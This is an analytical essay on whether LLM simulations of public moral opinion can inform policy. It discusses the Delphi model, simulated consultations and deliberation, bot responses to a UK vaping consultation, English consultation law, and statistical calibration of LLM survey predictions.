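The surgeon agrees that wealth shouldn't count, so the first correction applies her own standard. Researchers find this kind of bias by comparing how often rich and poor patients who are otherwise similar get the kidney, so they need data on wealth even though the corrected model won't use it.

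For the second correction, researchers tell surgeons that the 12-year estimate already allows for B's drinking, and measure how much the penalty falls. For the third, they vary how many facts surgeons see about each patient. If a surgeon takes off six points when she sees nine facts but only four points when she sees three facts, the extra two points may come from overload. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it is hard to tell whether such a difference comes from overload or from a sensible response to context, and that they have not tested all of these techniques.

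The corrected model ranks B first, but the surgeon still decides. The disagreement gives her a reason to stop and think, or to call the hospital's ethics committee if there is time.

### Who decides what counts as a bias?

One objection is that removing bias from a judgment requires first deciding which features ought to count, which is a moral question. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer that they use people's own standards to decide this. In their preliminary survey, the vast majority of participants said that race, gender, religion, wealth and several other features should not affect who gets a kidney. This answers the objection well in the case of the wealthy district.

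It doesn't work for B's children, because the participants disagreed about whether dependants should count. If favouring parents is a bias against childless people, B loses three points and A wins by 14 to 12. If the rest of the drinking penalty is also a prejudice, against people with an illness, B gets four points back and wins by 16 to 14. Who gets the kidney therefore depends on two questions that the surgeon's psychology can't settle.

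A majority vote on the features wouldn't make the method neutral either. Most participants said that past drinking should matter, so the vote would keep the penalty for it even if it is a prejudice. And if a surgeon sincerely believed in a feature that everyone else rejected, removing it would replace her values instead of helping her apply them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that editing the list of features requires assumptions and can introduce bias. They would test the edited list on new participants, which would at least reveal biases peculiar to the editor.

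The objection refutes any claim that the method is neutral, but it does little to weaken the case for correcting for ignorance. If the surgeon herself considers a fact relevant, she has reason to prefer the judgment she would make knowing it. Researchers can also check this correction by giving people the facts and asking them again. Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar tested Marshall's claim this way in 1976, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count the result as confirmation. A department that did this for its triage policy would have real people's informed judgments and might not need to predict them.

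### Weighing intuitions against principles

Another method makes the moral choices explicit. The philosopher John Rawls proposed using people's judgments about cases to test principles, and using principles to test the judgments. When the two conflict, people revise one or the other, and they continue until the two fit together. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane adapted the method to public policy in 2021, with data on public attitudes as one input. They would give those attitudes more influence where reasonable people disagree than where there is an ethical consensus.

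The ventilator survey by Wilkinson and colleagues shows how people's judgments could lead a department to revise one principle but not another. A department might start with the principle that the patient more likely to survive always gets the ventilator. Many respondents preferred a coin toss when the chances were almost equal, and they had a point, since doctors can't estimate survival that precisely. The department could revise its principle to cover only substantial differences. But respondents also preferred to save non-disabled patients, which conflicts with the principle that patients' lives have equal worth. The department should keep that principle and reject the intuition.

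Correcting people's judgments only for ignorance and confusion might leave the preference about disability in place. Reflective equilibrium can remove it, but only because somebody argues that equality matters more. Two departments with the same data could reach different conclusions, so each has to publish its reasons for others to criticise. An accurate proxy could supply intuitions about many more cases than a survey could, including unusual ones that expose a flaw in a principle, but the people responsible for the policy would still have to weigh those intuitions against their principles.

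### Delphi: describing morality or prescribing it?

Researchers argued publicly about these questions after the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. Visitors typed in an action and received a moral judgment. Delphi labeled killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong".

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they built Delphi. They took an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgments. Most of these came from 292,000 rules of thumb that crowdworkers had written about everyday situations, many taken from an advice column and Reddit forums. The researchers generated more examples by adding context, turning statements into questions and reversing some of the rules. For instance, to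 "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" they added "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", labeled as a statement people would disagree with. The collection therefore contains far fewer than 1.7 million separate opinions.

Crowdworkers accepted 92.8% of a sample of Delphi's verdicts on new examples, compared with 82.8% for GPT-3, which had seen 30 examples. Delphi matched the original label about 80% of the time when judging whether an action was good, bad or a matter of personal discretion.

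Jiang and colleagues called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it predicts what people judge rather than prescribing what is right. Within weeks, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), the first version of the critique by Talat and colleagues, called it an inconsistent model of normative ethics. They argued that a system that outputs "it's wrong" is prescribing, whatever its makers intended. Conflicting opinions belong in a description of what people judge but are a defect in a source of verdicts. Some of Delphi's verdicts weren't moral judgments, such as "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. Also, nobody is accountable for a verdict that comes from thousands of crowdworkers who will never hear of it.

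In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which covers people's beliefs in many countries, and wrote that treating majority opinion as binding "requires additional arguments". They are right, and the second line of the inference omits those arguments. But Delphi gave only a verdict, whereas a survey reports percentages for a named population in a particular year. If Delphi's output had been "about 80% of American crowdworkers would call this wrong", the complaint about prescribing would have been much weaker, but the complaint about accountability would apply again as soon as anyone acted on the number.

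The absence of some groups from Delphi's training data affected its answers. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi adapted versions of standard psychological questionnaires. Its answers ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. They also favoured treating everyone's welfare equally but rejected harming one person for the greater good. This resembles the morality of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, and the crowdworkers probably fitted that description, though the evidence on their politics comes from general studies of the crowdwork platform. Some answers didn't fit this pattern. Delphi condemned a family for eating their dead dog, which people who base their morality on harm tend to excuse, and it called putting ketchup on a Caesar salad wrong.

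An early version of Delphi answered "it's murder" when given "aborting a baby", and a later version answered "it's acceptable". In a 2021 Pew poll, 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal in all or most cases. A user couldn't have learned from either answer that the country was divided. Fraser and colleagues doubt that giving percentages would be enough, and ask whether a 70 to 30 split among annotators is any guide to how a machine should act. It is a guide only if we add a premise about what majorities are entitled to decide.

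In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the Delphi team narrowed its claims, describing Delphi as predicting the judgments of US participants, mostly educated and white. The team had also tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as that poor people have the right to own property. Delphi rejected 1.3% of all the statements, but about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class.

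The team concluded that crowd judgments need to be corrected by moral principles, as Rawls had argued, and built a hybrid version of Delphi that also applied ten moral rules, such as "do not kill". Its accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally extreme questions that users had written to trick Delphi, but fell by 2.0% on the original collection of crowd judgments. One would expect that fall if predicting judgments and judging well are different tasks.

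Jiang and colleagues now say that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide, and leave open whether a successor could give moral advice. Talat and colleagues consider such systems unsafe however accurate they are. If accuracy means matching the crowd's judgments, they are right that greater accuracy wouldn't help. But the hybrid is a different proposal, because people can see its rules and argue about them.

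### Verdicts and reasons

Matching people's verdicts is also weak evidence that a model can handle moral questions well. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of LLMs. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, such as the majority view of crowdworkers.

Their main complaint is that researchers do nearly all the work of picking out the morally relevant facts before the test begins. A typical test item is a few sentences long and contains little besides those facts. In a real application to an ethics committee, the fact that a surgeon will recruit his own patients might appear only in a staffing table on page 140. A model could correctly judge every short version of the case and still miss the problem in the application. Only one of the 69 papers had a model pick out the relevant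 facts from a raw stream of information.

Snoswell and colleagues also object to treating the majority's answer as the truth. On most complex moral questions reasonable people disagree, so a mismatch may simply put the model in a respectable minority. Majority judgments can even contradict each other. Suppose three members of an ethics committee agree that a study is acceptable only if its risks are low and its consent form is adequate:

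| | Are the risks low? | Is the consent form adequate? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for approval and a majority also votes against approval. Even a model that predicted the majority perfectly on all three questions would reproduce this contradiction, giving a rejection with no grounds for it. The committee can resolve the contradiction by talking, and might find that the second member's worry about consent disappears if the researchers change one sentence.

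Snoswell and colleagues would hold a model to the standards people hold each other to. Its verdicts should stay within the range of reasonable views, it should treat similar cases alike and support its verdicts with adequate reasons, and its mistakes should be understandable. Reasons help people cooperate by letting them predict how others will decide the next case, and giving reasons shows respect to those who disagree.

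An LLM will produce reasons whenever someone asks for them, but those reasons may have nothing to do with its verdict, and none of the 69 papers checked whether they did. A simple partial test is to fix the problem the LLM cites and ask again. For example, if it rejects the ventilator survey and cites the lack of a helpline for distressed respondents, the committee can add one. If the LLM still rejects the survey and can't identify another problem, its stated reason probably didn't produce the verdict.

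Whether a decision-maker needs reasons as well as a verdict depends on the use. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope that people will come to trust a moral AI as drivers trust GPS, but a surgeon who follows its advice cannot confirm that it was right in the way a driver can see that she has arrived. A verdict alone may be enough for a choice that is easy to reverse, such as which of two leaflets to test first. Reasons are needed when a patient is entitled to know why she was passed over, when researchers have to fix a rejected study, or when the decision will set a precedent. A committee can take reasons from an LLM, even if those reasons did not produce the LLM's verdict, provided that the members have checked the argument and are willing to defend it as their own.

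## What is lost when simulation replaces consultation?

Suppose the health department has simulated public opinion on its ventilator policy, which gives priority to the patients most likely to survive and breaks ties by age. The simulation produced percentages for every group and forty pages of objections from simulated patients. A real consultation would take another three months, and officials would like to skip it.

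Government departments consult the public to learn facts they lack and to hear objections they didn't foresee. A good consultation also lets people change their minds together, gives them a say, and makes officials answer for what they decide. Simulation serves some of these purposes much better than others. Consultation is a poor way to measure public opinion because people choose whether to respond. Officials who only wanted to count supporters would lose little by skipping it, and a decent survey would do better.

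### Facts and objections

Suppose the draft policy estimates survival partly from a patient's first blood-oxygen reading. A nurse writes in to explain that ambulance crews in her county give oxygen before they take the reading. Her hospital's patients therefore look healthier on paper than they are, and would move up the queue for ventilators. Nobody has published this. An LLM answering as a nurse might warn that records differ between hospitals, which is sensible, but it couldn't know about this county. It might also invent a county, and somebody would have to check. (An LLM can find facts that are in print and that officials have missed, but that is a literature search, and the model doesn't need to pretend to be a nurse to do it.)

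Simulation is more useful for listing objections, but simulated respondents may leave some out. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) explored this with 19 US-based researchers, mostly academics, who use in-depth interviews. Each researcher re-ran part of a recent interview study with GPT-4 as the participant and compared its answers with a real participant's transcript.

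At first the researchers were surprised by how familiar the answers were. One who had interviewed older people recognised the complaint that care home residents have little control over their routines. Simulated residents would probably make the same complaint to the health department, which ought to hear it.

The differences appeared as the conversations went on. GPT-4's answers averaged 356 words and were detailed, but tended to be tidy lists of concerns. Real ride-hailing drivers had told one researcher about particular incidents, such as a car breaking down on a Saturday evening. Human participants also wandered off the subject, and their tangents were often useful. An artist had volunteered that his creative process starts with mushrooms or cannabis, and the interviewer doubted that a model could be prompted to say this.

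Another researcher gave GPT-4 prompts about two students admitted to an elite university. When the prompt included no other details, GPT-4 described a student with plenty of resources and a supportive family. When the student was a low-income Latina from Texas, its answers focused on what her community lacked and overlooked its strengths.

These researchers interview people for a living and knew which answers came from GPT-4, so they may have judged it harshly. They also used a model from early 2024 with fairly short instructions, and a current one might well produce better stories. But they could see what was missing only by comparing the simulated answers with real transcripts, which a department that skipped its consultation would not have.

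Officials who replace a consultation with a simulation also choose all the respondents. One researcher told Kapania and colleagues, "You get to dictate who you're talking to." Kapania and colleagues add that being able to rewrite and repeat a prompt invites confirmation bias. Officials who write personas for a frail pensioner and a worried parent may never think to write one for a nurse who knows about ambulances.

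### Artificial inclusion

Advocates sometimes present simulation as a way to include more people. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew et al., 2024) reviews proposals to replace human participants with AI in psychology, user research and AI development. The proposals' aims included cutting costs and making data more diverse. Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing people conflicts with representation, inclusion and understanding, the values that justify involving them.

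The health department could add 500 simulated wheelchair users to its sample this afternoon. Its data would look more diverse, and the number of wheelchair users who had influenced the policy would still be zero. This would be true even if every simulated answer were accurate. (Often they wouldn't be, since simulations tend to do worst for disadvantaged groups.)

Kapania and colleagues' interviewees were also concerned that simulation removes people's consent and agency. A care-home resident whom the department simulates instead of consulting cannot refuse to take part, object that the department has asked the wrong question, or complain that its summary distorts her views.

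Some people, such as those with profound learning disabilities, can't respond to any consultation, so somebody else always speaks for them. A defender of simulation could point to these cases, but the speaker is usually a relative or an advocate who knows the person. Other people who know the person can challenge what the advocate says, and an advocate who gets it wrong has to face them.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) tests a compromise between simulation and consultation. An AI agent interviews a real person, then represents that person in a discussion with other agents, which play members of the public, governments and companies. In another version, a single AI "policy writer" conducts all the interviews and then reasons alone. In both versions, real people choose to take part and can raise issues nobody expected. The agent gives them a say only if they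 can see what it said for them and overrule it. They also don't hear from each other, which matters if the department wants people to reconsider their views as well as state them.

### Simulated deliberation

Suppose a man who favours breaking ties by age comes to a public meeting. He sits next to a woman of 66 who is bringing up two grandchildren, and by the end he wants the policy to consider dependants, or to drop the age rule. She has learned how few ties the doctors expect. Political theorists value deliberation partly because they think people reach more considered judgments when they hear balanced information and each other's arguments.

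LLMs can produce something that looks like such a meeting. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) put simulated Koreans into groups of six, split evenly on a policy question, and had them debate for three rounds. The agents were respectful, answered each other's points and gave reasons for both sides. Between 35% and 50% of them changed position.

The researchers then repeated the debates with each agent seeing only its own earlier turns. In five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same average split as in the original debates, so the agents had mostly been changing their minds without any help from the discussion. The quality of a transcript also didn't show whether discussion had changed anyone's mind, because groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well on nearly every measure of good discussion.

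Jang and colleagues also had a real deliberation to compare with. In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel studied the arguments and then met for three days. For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey. The agents received summaries of both sides' arguments and debated them.

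| Share for finishing the reactors, among those who took a side | At the start | After reading the arguments | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| Six LLMs (lowest to highest) | 29% to 89% | 34% to 63% | 31% to 49% |

In all six models, the agents ended with a majority for stopping construction, while the real panel recommended completing it. A government relying on any of these simulations would have received the opposite advice. The models had information about the real panel's recommendation, but giving the plant a fictional name brought none of them more than two points closer to the real result.

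The main change in the real panel also doesn't show in its steady 59%, because that figure leaves out people who were undecided. They fell from more than a third of the panel to about 3%, and those who made up their minds divided in much the same way as those who already had a view.

Another experiment suggests why the simulated discussions achieved so little. The researchers gave each agent an argument against its position and varied who had supposedly made it. In every model, fewer agents switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. When the researchers labelled it as the agent's own earlier statement, 81% to 93% switched. In the department's meeting, by contrast, the man might take the point about grandchildren more seriously because it comes from someone who is raising them.

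Jang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, and three rounds of text offer much less than three days with experts and moderators, so better simulations may be possible. For now, they suggest using simulated debates to find arguments for people to consider, though they had no data on real people's arguments to test this use.

### Groups of LLMs and groups of people

A simulated group may change its judgment in the same direction as a human group but for different reasons. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model first rated the acceptability of the harmful act from 1 to 7 on its own. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed the act for six rounds and tried to agree, before each gave a final rating privately.

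Groups of models found it more acceptable to harm one person to benefit several after discussion. In dilemmas where the harm is direct and personal, such as pushing someone, discussion raised the odds of a higher acceptability rating by about 80%. It made no significant difference in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch. Every model showed the effect, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

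Several studies have found a similar shift in human groups. The best explanation so far, from a separate 2025 experiment, is that people in groups pay more attention to consequences, while their respect for moral rules stays the same. No single explanation covered all the LLM groups. Some models became more willing to break moral rules, for example. Features of an argument that make people more utilitarian, such as its emotional tone, didn't affect the models that way.

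Suppose the department wants to know whether doctors should be allowed to take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with better prospects. A panel of LLMs would probably favour this more after discussing it, and so might a panel of citizens. But if the number of lives saved had persuaded the citizens, they would change their minds again on learning that the number was small, while a model that had simply become readier to break a rule might not. The human evidence is also mixed. Keshmirian and colleagues cite another study in which people who discussed how to divide scarce resources moved towards helping whoever was worst off. A citizens' panel on ventilators could be drawn both to saving more lives and to helping the worst off, and the experiment with LLMs can't show which would prevail.

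The LLM groups consisted of identical copies with no personas, so they were not meant to represent a public. Their results still suggest that checking a model's moral judgments one answer at a time may not show how several copies will judge together.

### A say, an answer and the law

Simulated respondents never follow up on a decision, but the nurse can if the department rejects her point about oxygen readings. She can ask why, compare the published policy with what she wrote, take the matter to her MP or a newspaper, and perhaps challenge the decision in court.

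English law protects some of this. It doesn't require consultation on every policy, but a duty arises if an Act of Parliament imposes one, or if a public body has promised to consult or has regularly done so. NHS bodies, for example, have a statutory duty to involve patients in planning services. A body that consults voluntarily must still do it properly. The courts judge this by the Gunning principles, which come from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent:

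1. The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond.
3. It must allow adequate time for this.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides.

A department can easily run a simulation while a policy is at a formative stage. But consultation also requires it to give the people affected reasons for the proposal and time to respond, and then to take their responses into account. A department that consulted only an LLM would have done none of this, and a court would almost certainly conclude that it had not consulted at all, rather than that it had consulted badly.

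Even an accurate simulation wouldn't be an adequate substitute for consultation, because the law treats consultation as more than a way to collect information. The UK Supreme Court endorsed principles of fair consultation in 2014, in a case against the London borough of Haringey. The council had asked residents about cutting council tax support for poorer households without mentioning alternatives, such as raising the tax or using its reserves. Lord Wilson explained that fair consultation leads to better decisions, spares people a sense of injustice and reflects the principle of democracy. A good simulation might improve decisions, but residents who discover that the council asked a model instead of them are likely to feel more injustice.

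A simulation can cause legal trouble for a later consultation. Suppose simulated respondents strongly support the age rule, and the minister tells colleagues that the matter is settled. If the department then opens a consultation, real respondents could argue that the proposal was no longer at a formative stage. If the department plans to rely on the simulated figures, fairness may also require it to disclose them so that people can dispute them.

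The law allows simulation in many other cases. Most small decisions carry no duty to consult, and the Gunning principles don't stop the department from testing its consultation paper on an LLM first. If simulated readers misunderstand how the tie-break works, fixing the explanation helps the department meet the second principle.

### Opinions that the model helped to form

A model's prediction of people's opinions can also be accurate because people got those opinions from the model. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how far a chatbot can move people's moral views. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and one that argued for whatever produces the most well-being overall.

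In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and their views moved towards the chatbot's. The two groups ended up almost one standard deviation apart in the weight they gave to consequences, and 0.9 apart in the weight they gave to rules. When they judged the dilemmas alone two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.73 and 0.53.

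In the second study, 274 Americans worked through the dilemmas and then answered questions about 11 possible new policies, including compulsory organ donation and quarantine enforcement. The chatbots never mentioned these policies. Even so, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot gave more weight to moral rules than a control group did, and this predicted less support for ten of the policies and less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The other chatbot had no such effect.

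Ordinary chatbots don't spend 20 conversations arguing for one moral theory, so everyday effects are probably smaller. Participants in the first study also faced the same dilemmas each time, and some may have remembered their earlier answers. The policy results estimate only the chatbot's indirect effect on people's support for policies, through their moral leanings, and not its total effect.

But the shift doesn't have to be large to confuse anyone checking a proxy. Suppose that, left to themselves, 50% of people would support breaking ties by age, and that an LLM predicts 70%. Now suppose a quarter of the public asks that LLM about the policy, and 70% of them come away supporting it. Overall support becomes 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 70 = 55%. The model's error has fallen from 20 points to 15, though nobody has improved the model. (Lyu and colleagues did not test this loop, and nobody knows how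 strong it is in practice.)

A view that someone picked up from a chatbot is still their own, just as it would be if it came from a newspaper or a campaign, so the department shouldn't discount it. But if the public and the model agree because one learned from the other, their views aren't independent, and their agreement is no longer a sign that either is right. A company that adjusts how its model discusses old age could also affect the policy twice, once through the people who talk to the model and again through the department that uses it to predict what they think.

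### Real consultations can be terrible

The comparison so far has been too favourable to consultation. In practice, a consultation on ventilators would draw responses from medical colleges, charities and people with strong feelings, but from hardly anyone who lives in a care home. It could also receive a large number of responses submitted under invented identities.

In October 2023 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care opened a consultation on smoking and youth vaping, which included a proposal to restrict disposable vapes. Of the 118,756 responses, 90,835 (76%) were classed as the work of bots. Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore studied the interference using official reports and a freedom of information request, and published their findings in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. Nearly all the bot responses opposed the restrictions, and removing those responses reversed the balance of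 opinion (University of Bath, *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation*, 2026). Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, quotes a press report that 79.6% of the valid responses favoured the restrictions. If all the valid respondents answered that question, counting the bots would have cut support to about 19%.

The responses needed no AI, although some newspapers attributed them to AI bots. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), every one consisted only of multiple-choice answers, and all but two of the 90,835 answered just three questions. Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification themselves or establish who was responsible, though they note that tobacco companies have swamped earlier consultations with favourable responses.

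The department caught the bots, left them out and went ahead with a ban. But Ireland's health department, which ran a vaping consultation soon afterwards that drew 15,821 responses, told The Irish Times that it couldn't identify fraudulent ones because it had collected no identifying information (*Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told*, 2024). Real people can also send words that aren't theirs. Davey's *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (2023) reported that 26% of individual vapers' responses to an Australian consultation used text from an industry campaign's template.

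Officials who want to estimate public support shouldn't prefer consultation to a carefully built model of the whole population, but they shouldn't prefer the model to a survey either. The bots distorted the number of responses, which was never a good measure of opinion because the respondents were volunteers. Ninety thousand identical clicks don't make an argument any better, and the nurse's letter about oxygen readings would be just as useful with or without the bots, provided that somebody found it.

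LLMs make that condition harder to meet. A campaign could now send 90,000 different letters, each with its own invented nurse and county. This seriously threatens consultation as a source of facts, and officials will need to know who is writing to them. But it would be a strange reason to turn to simulated respondents, because their answers are also machine-written and attributed to people who don't exist, although the department would know this.

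Officials have better remedies for both problems. They can invite a random sample of the public to a panel, which bots can't join and which isn't limited to people with strong feelings, and they can visit care homes. These cost money, but AI may save some of it while keeping people involved. The UK government has a tool called Consult that sorts and summarises what real respondents write. Government Technology's *"Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation* reports an estimate that the tool could save 75,000 days of officials' work a year across about 500 consultations. A summary can also omit the nurse's letter, so someone would need to check what it leaves out, but officials would at least have received the letter.

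### When a simulated focus group is defensible

Little law applies to the many smaller exercises, such as focus groups, that fall between a private experiment and a formal consultation. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for political parties that want to simulate focus groups. The rules depend first on the group's purpose, which may be to find out how voters form and justify their views by talking to each other, or only to compare some messages quickly.

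For the former, Novelli and colleagues rule out simulated participants altogether, however low the stakes. They cite evidence that LLM agents are too agreeable, drift away from their assigned characters and suppress minority views. AI may still help to plan the session or analyse the transcript. For comparing messages, the requirements rise with the harm that a wrong answer could do:

| What depends on the result | Minimum requirement |
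|---|---|
| Internal learning only | LLM personas, with or without real data behind them |
| Real decisions that are limited and fairly easy to reverse | Simulations built on real data, with a quick check against people |
| Decisions where errors spread widely and cost a lot | Simulations corrected against people, and real groups or experiments before anything goes ahead |

The health department could use a simulation to cut twelve descriptions of the tie-break down to three (top row). It might also use one to choose the order of topics for a public meeting (middle row). For the wording of a leaflet that goes to every household (bottom row), a simulation can help the department choose what to test on people, but its results aren't enough to decide what to print. To understand what families of disabled patients mean when they call a rule unfair, the department has to talk to them.

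The framework is built on other people's findings, and nobody has shown that parties that follow it make better decisions. Where one row ends and the next begins is also a matter of judgment. In Novelli and colleagues' example, a party whose decision falls in the middle row runs three live focus groups, more than the table requires. A bad slogan mainly hurts the party that picks it, but a bad triage rule hurts patients who had no part in choosing it, so a health department should probably treat the table's requirements as minimum standards.

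Novelli and colleagues also describe two dangers that would apply to a government department. One is "results shopping", in which rival factions commission simulations until they get the answer they want. The other is a gradual loss of skill. Busy staff will keep choosing simulations because they take hours, while focus groups take weeks. After a few years, nobody will have much practice at running a real group or noticing when people are agreeing only to be polite. A department could maintain these skills by running some live groups even when it doesn't strictly need them, but this would use up part of the time and money it had hoped to save.

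## How should a proxy be tested before it informs a decision?

Suppose an LLM predicts that 70% of adults would approve of the health department's triage policy. The department could check how well the model did on earlier questions, which Hullman and colleagues call heuristic validation. Or it could ask some real people this question and use their answers to correct the prediction, which they call statistical calibration. They accept heuristic validation for exploring ideas, but argue that research meant to settle a question needs calibration.

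### Why a good record is not enough

In heuristic validation, researchers compare simulated and human results on questions that people have already answered, then trust the model on similar questions that people haven't answered. Some methods have done well in such comparisons. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method, developed by PyMC Labs with Colgate-Palmolive, that turns an LLM's written reactions to products into ratings. Across 57 surveys on personal-care products, its rankings of how likely people were to buy each product were about 90% as reliable as those from a repeat survey of people.

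The department can't assume similar accuracy on ventilators. The model's training data may have included the earlier questions or reports of the answers, in which case its score on them would overstate its accuracy on a new question. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers rarely check for this.

A high replication rate can also hide a high rate of false positives. In a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments that Hullman and colleagues cite, LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none, so part of their success came from a tendency to find effects whether or not they existed in people. On sensitive topics such as race and gender, the share of effects they reproduced fell from 77% to 42%. A policy that ranks patients by age is probably closer to these topics, so the lower figure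 is more relevant to it.

A model that is usually right can still lead to a wrong conclusion if its errors fall mostly on particular groups or cases. In one simulation, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but an estimate calculated from its labels was off by roughly 30%. The estimate's 95% confidence interval contained the true value only about 40% of the time, instead of the expected 95%.

A record does carry over in one situation, when the department has a complete list of the questions it might ask and tests the model on a random sample of them. In the ventilator example, the six patient features gave 265,356 possible pairs. The department could put 500 random pairs to both people and the model, and the model's error on those would be a fair estimate of its error on the rest, even if it had memorised some of the pairs. The estimate wouldn't apply to a question outside the list, such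 as whether families should be able to appeal.

### Correcting the prediction

For calibration, the department asks a random sample of real people whether they approve of the policy, and has the model predict each person's answer. Then

corrected estimate = average prediction over all simulated cases + average of (human answer − model's prediction) in the calibration sample

With invented numbers:

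| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Model's prediction for 50,000 simulated adults | 70% approve |
| Model's prediction for the 400 real adults in the calibration sample | 71% approve |
| Those 400 adults' real answers | 59% approve |
| Average human-minus-model difference | 59 − 71 = −12 points |
| Corrected estimate | 70 − 12 = 58% |

The method doesn't assume that the model is accurate. If the model had predicted 90% approval for both groups, the difference would be −31 points and the corrected estimate would be 59%, the same as the survey result.

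The correction assumes that the 400 people come from the same population as the simulated adults, or that the department can reweight them to match, and that the model has not learned from their answers. If the department recruited them through a hospital website, the corrected estimate would have the same bias as that sample, however many simulated adults it added. The correction also applies only to the question it was estimated for, so the department can't subtract 12 points from the model's prediction for a different draft.

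Nor can it subtract 12 points for every group. The model might be 9 points too high for most people and 40 points too high for disabled people. A sample of 400 would include too few members of a small group to measure such a difference, so the department has to recruit more people from each group that the policy would affect and calculate that group's difference separately. (Statisticians can also model how the error varies with people's characteristics and adjust each prediction, but with few human answers the adjustment may fit accidents of the sample.)

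### How many interviews does the model save?

The 400 people's answers alone would have given an estimate of 59% with a margin of error of 4.8 points, so the department should ask whether the model improved on that. With a weak model, the simple correction makes the estimate less precise, because it adds the noise in the model's answers to the noise in the people's. If the simulated answers are yes or no, and their correlation with the same people's real answers is 0.28, the corrected estimate is 58% with a margin of about 5.6 points.

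A method called prediction-powered inference avoids this by giving the model a weight, λ:

estimate = human average − λ × (model's average for the calibration sample − model's average for all simulated cases)

With λ = 1, this gives the simple correction, 59 − (71 − 70) = 58. With λ = 0, the model has no effect on the estimate. The best λ is larger when the model predicts individuals better. Here it is about 0.3, which gives an estimate of 58.7% with a margin of 4.6 points, 0.2 points narrower than without the 50,000 simulated adults.

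In general, if ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual individual answers, the best weighting multiplies the variance of the human average by 1 − ρ². Even with unlimited simulated answers, *n* people are then worth at most

*n* ÷ (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation (ρ) | What 1,000 people are worth | People needed to match a survey of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1,085 | 922 |
| 0.5 | 1,333 | 750 |
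| 0.7 | 1,961 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 5,263 | 190 |

These correlations are illustrative. The 0.28 comes from the test of personas on family values in 32 countries. It pools many questions, and the correlation for a single question may well be lower. A value of 0.7 would be optimistic for a moral question.

In practice, adding model predictions to human answers has improved precision only slightly. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, proposed using LLM predictions to supplement human answers. Hullman and colleagues report that when this team added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, the result was at best as precise as 11,275 human decisions. That is about the gain to expect when predictions and human decisions have a correlation of 0.35. Another team added predictions to 100 human answers from each of two large social surveys and gained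 up to 14%. Better models should increase these gains, though people's own inconsistency limits how far.

Many published tests don't measure how much a model would save, because they compare the overall spread of answers rather than individuals' answers. Ku, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, propose a more useful test. They give an LLM a person's answers to one set of questions and check how well it predicts the same person's answers to another.

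Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human answers to measure the model's error would be just as satisfied with those answers alone. For a single national percentage, they usually would. At £5 an interview, a model with a correlation of 0.28 would save the department £390 on a survey of 1,000 people, which is less than the statistician would cost.

The savings would be larger if each answer were expensive to collect, as with long interviews of intensive-care doctors or people with a rare disease. But Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) expect simulated answers to be less accurate for populations that cost more to reach, as they write in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR).

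A department that still wants to try can use *mixedsubjects* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), a free software package for randomised experiments. It calculates corrected effects and works out how to split a budget between people and simulated answers. It would suit a test of two leaflets, for example.

### One public, 252 simulations

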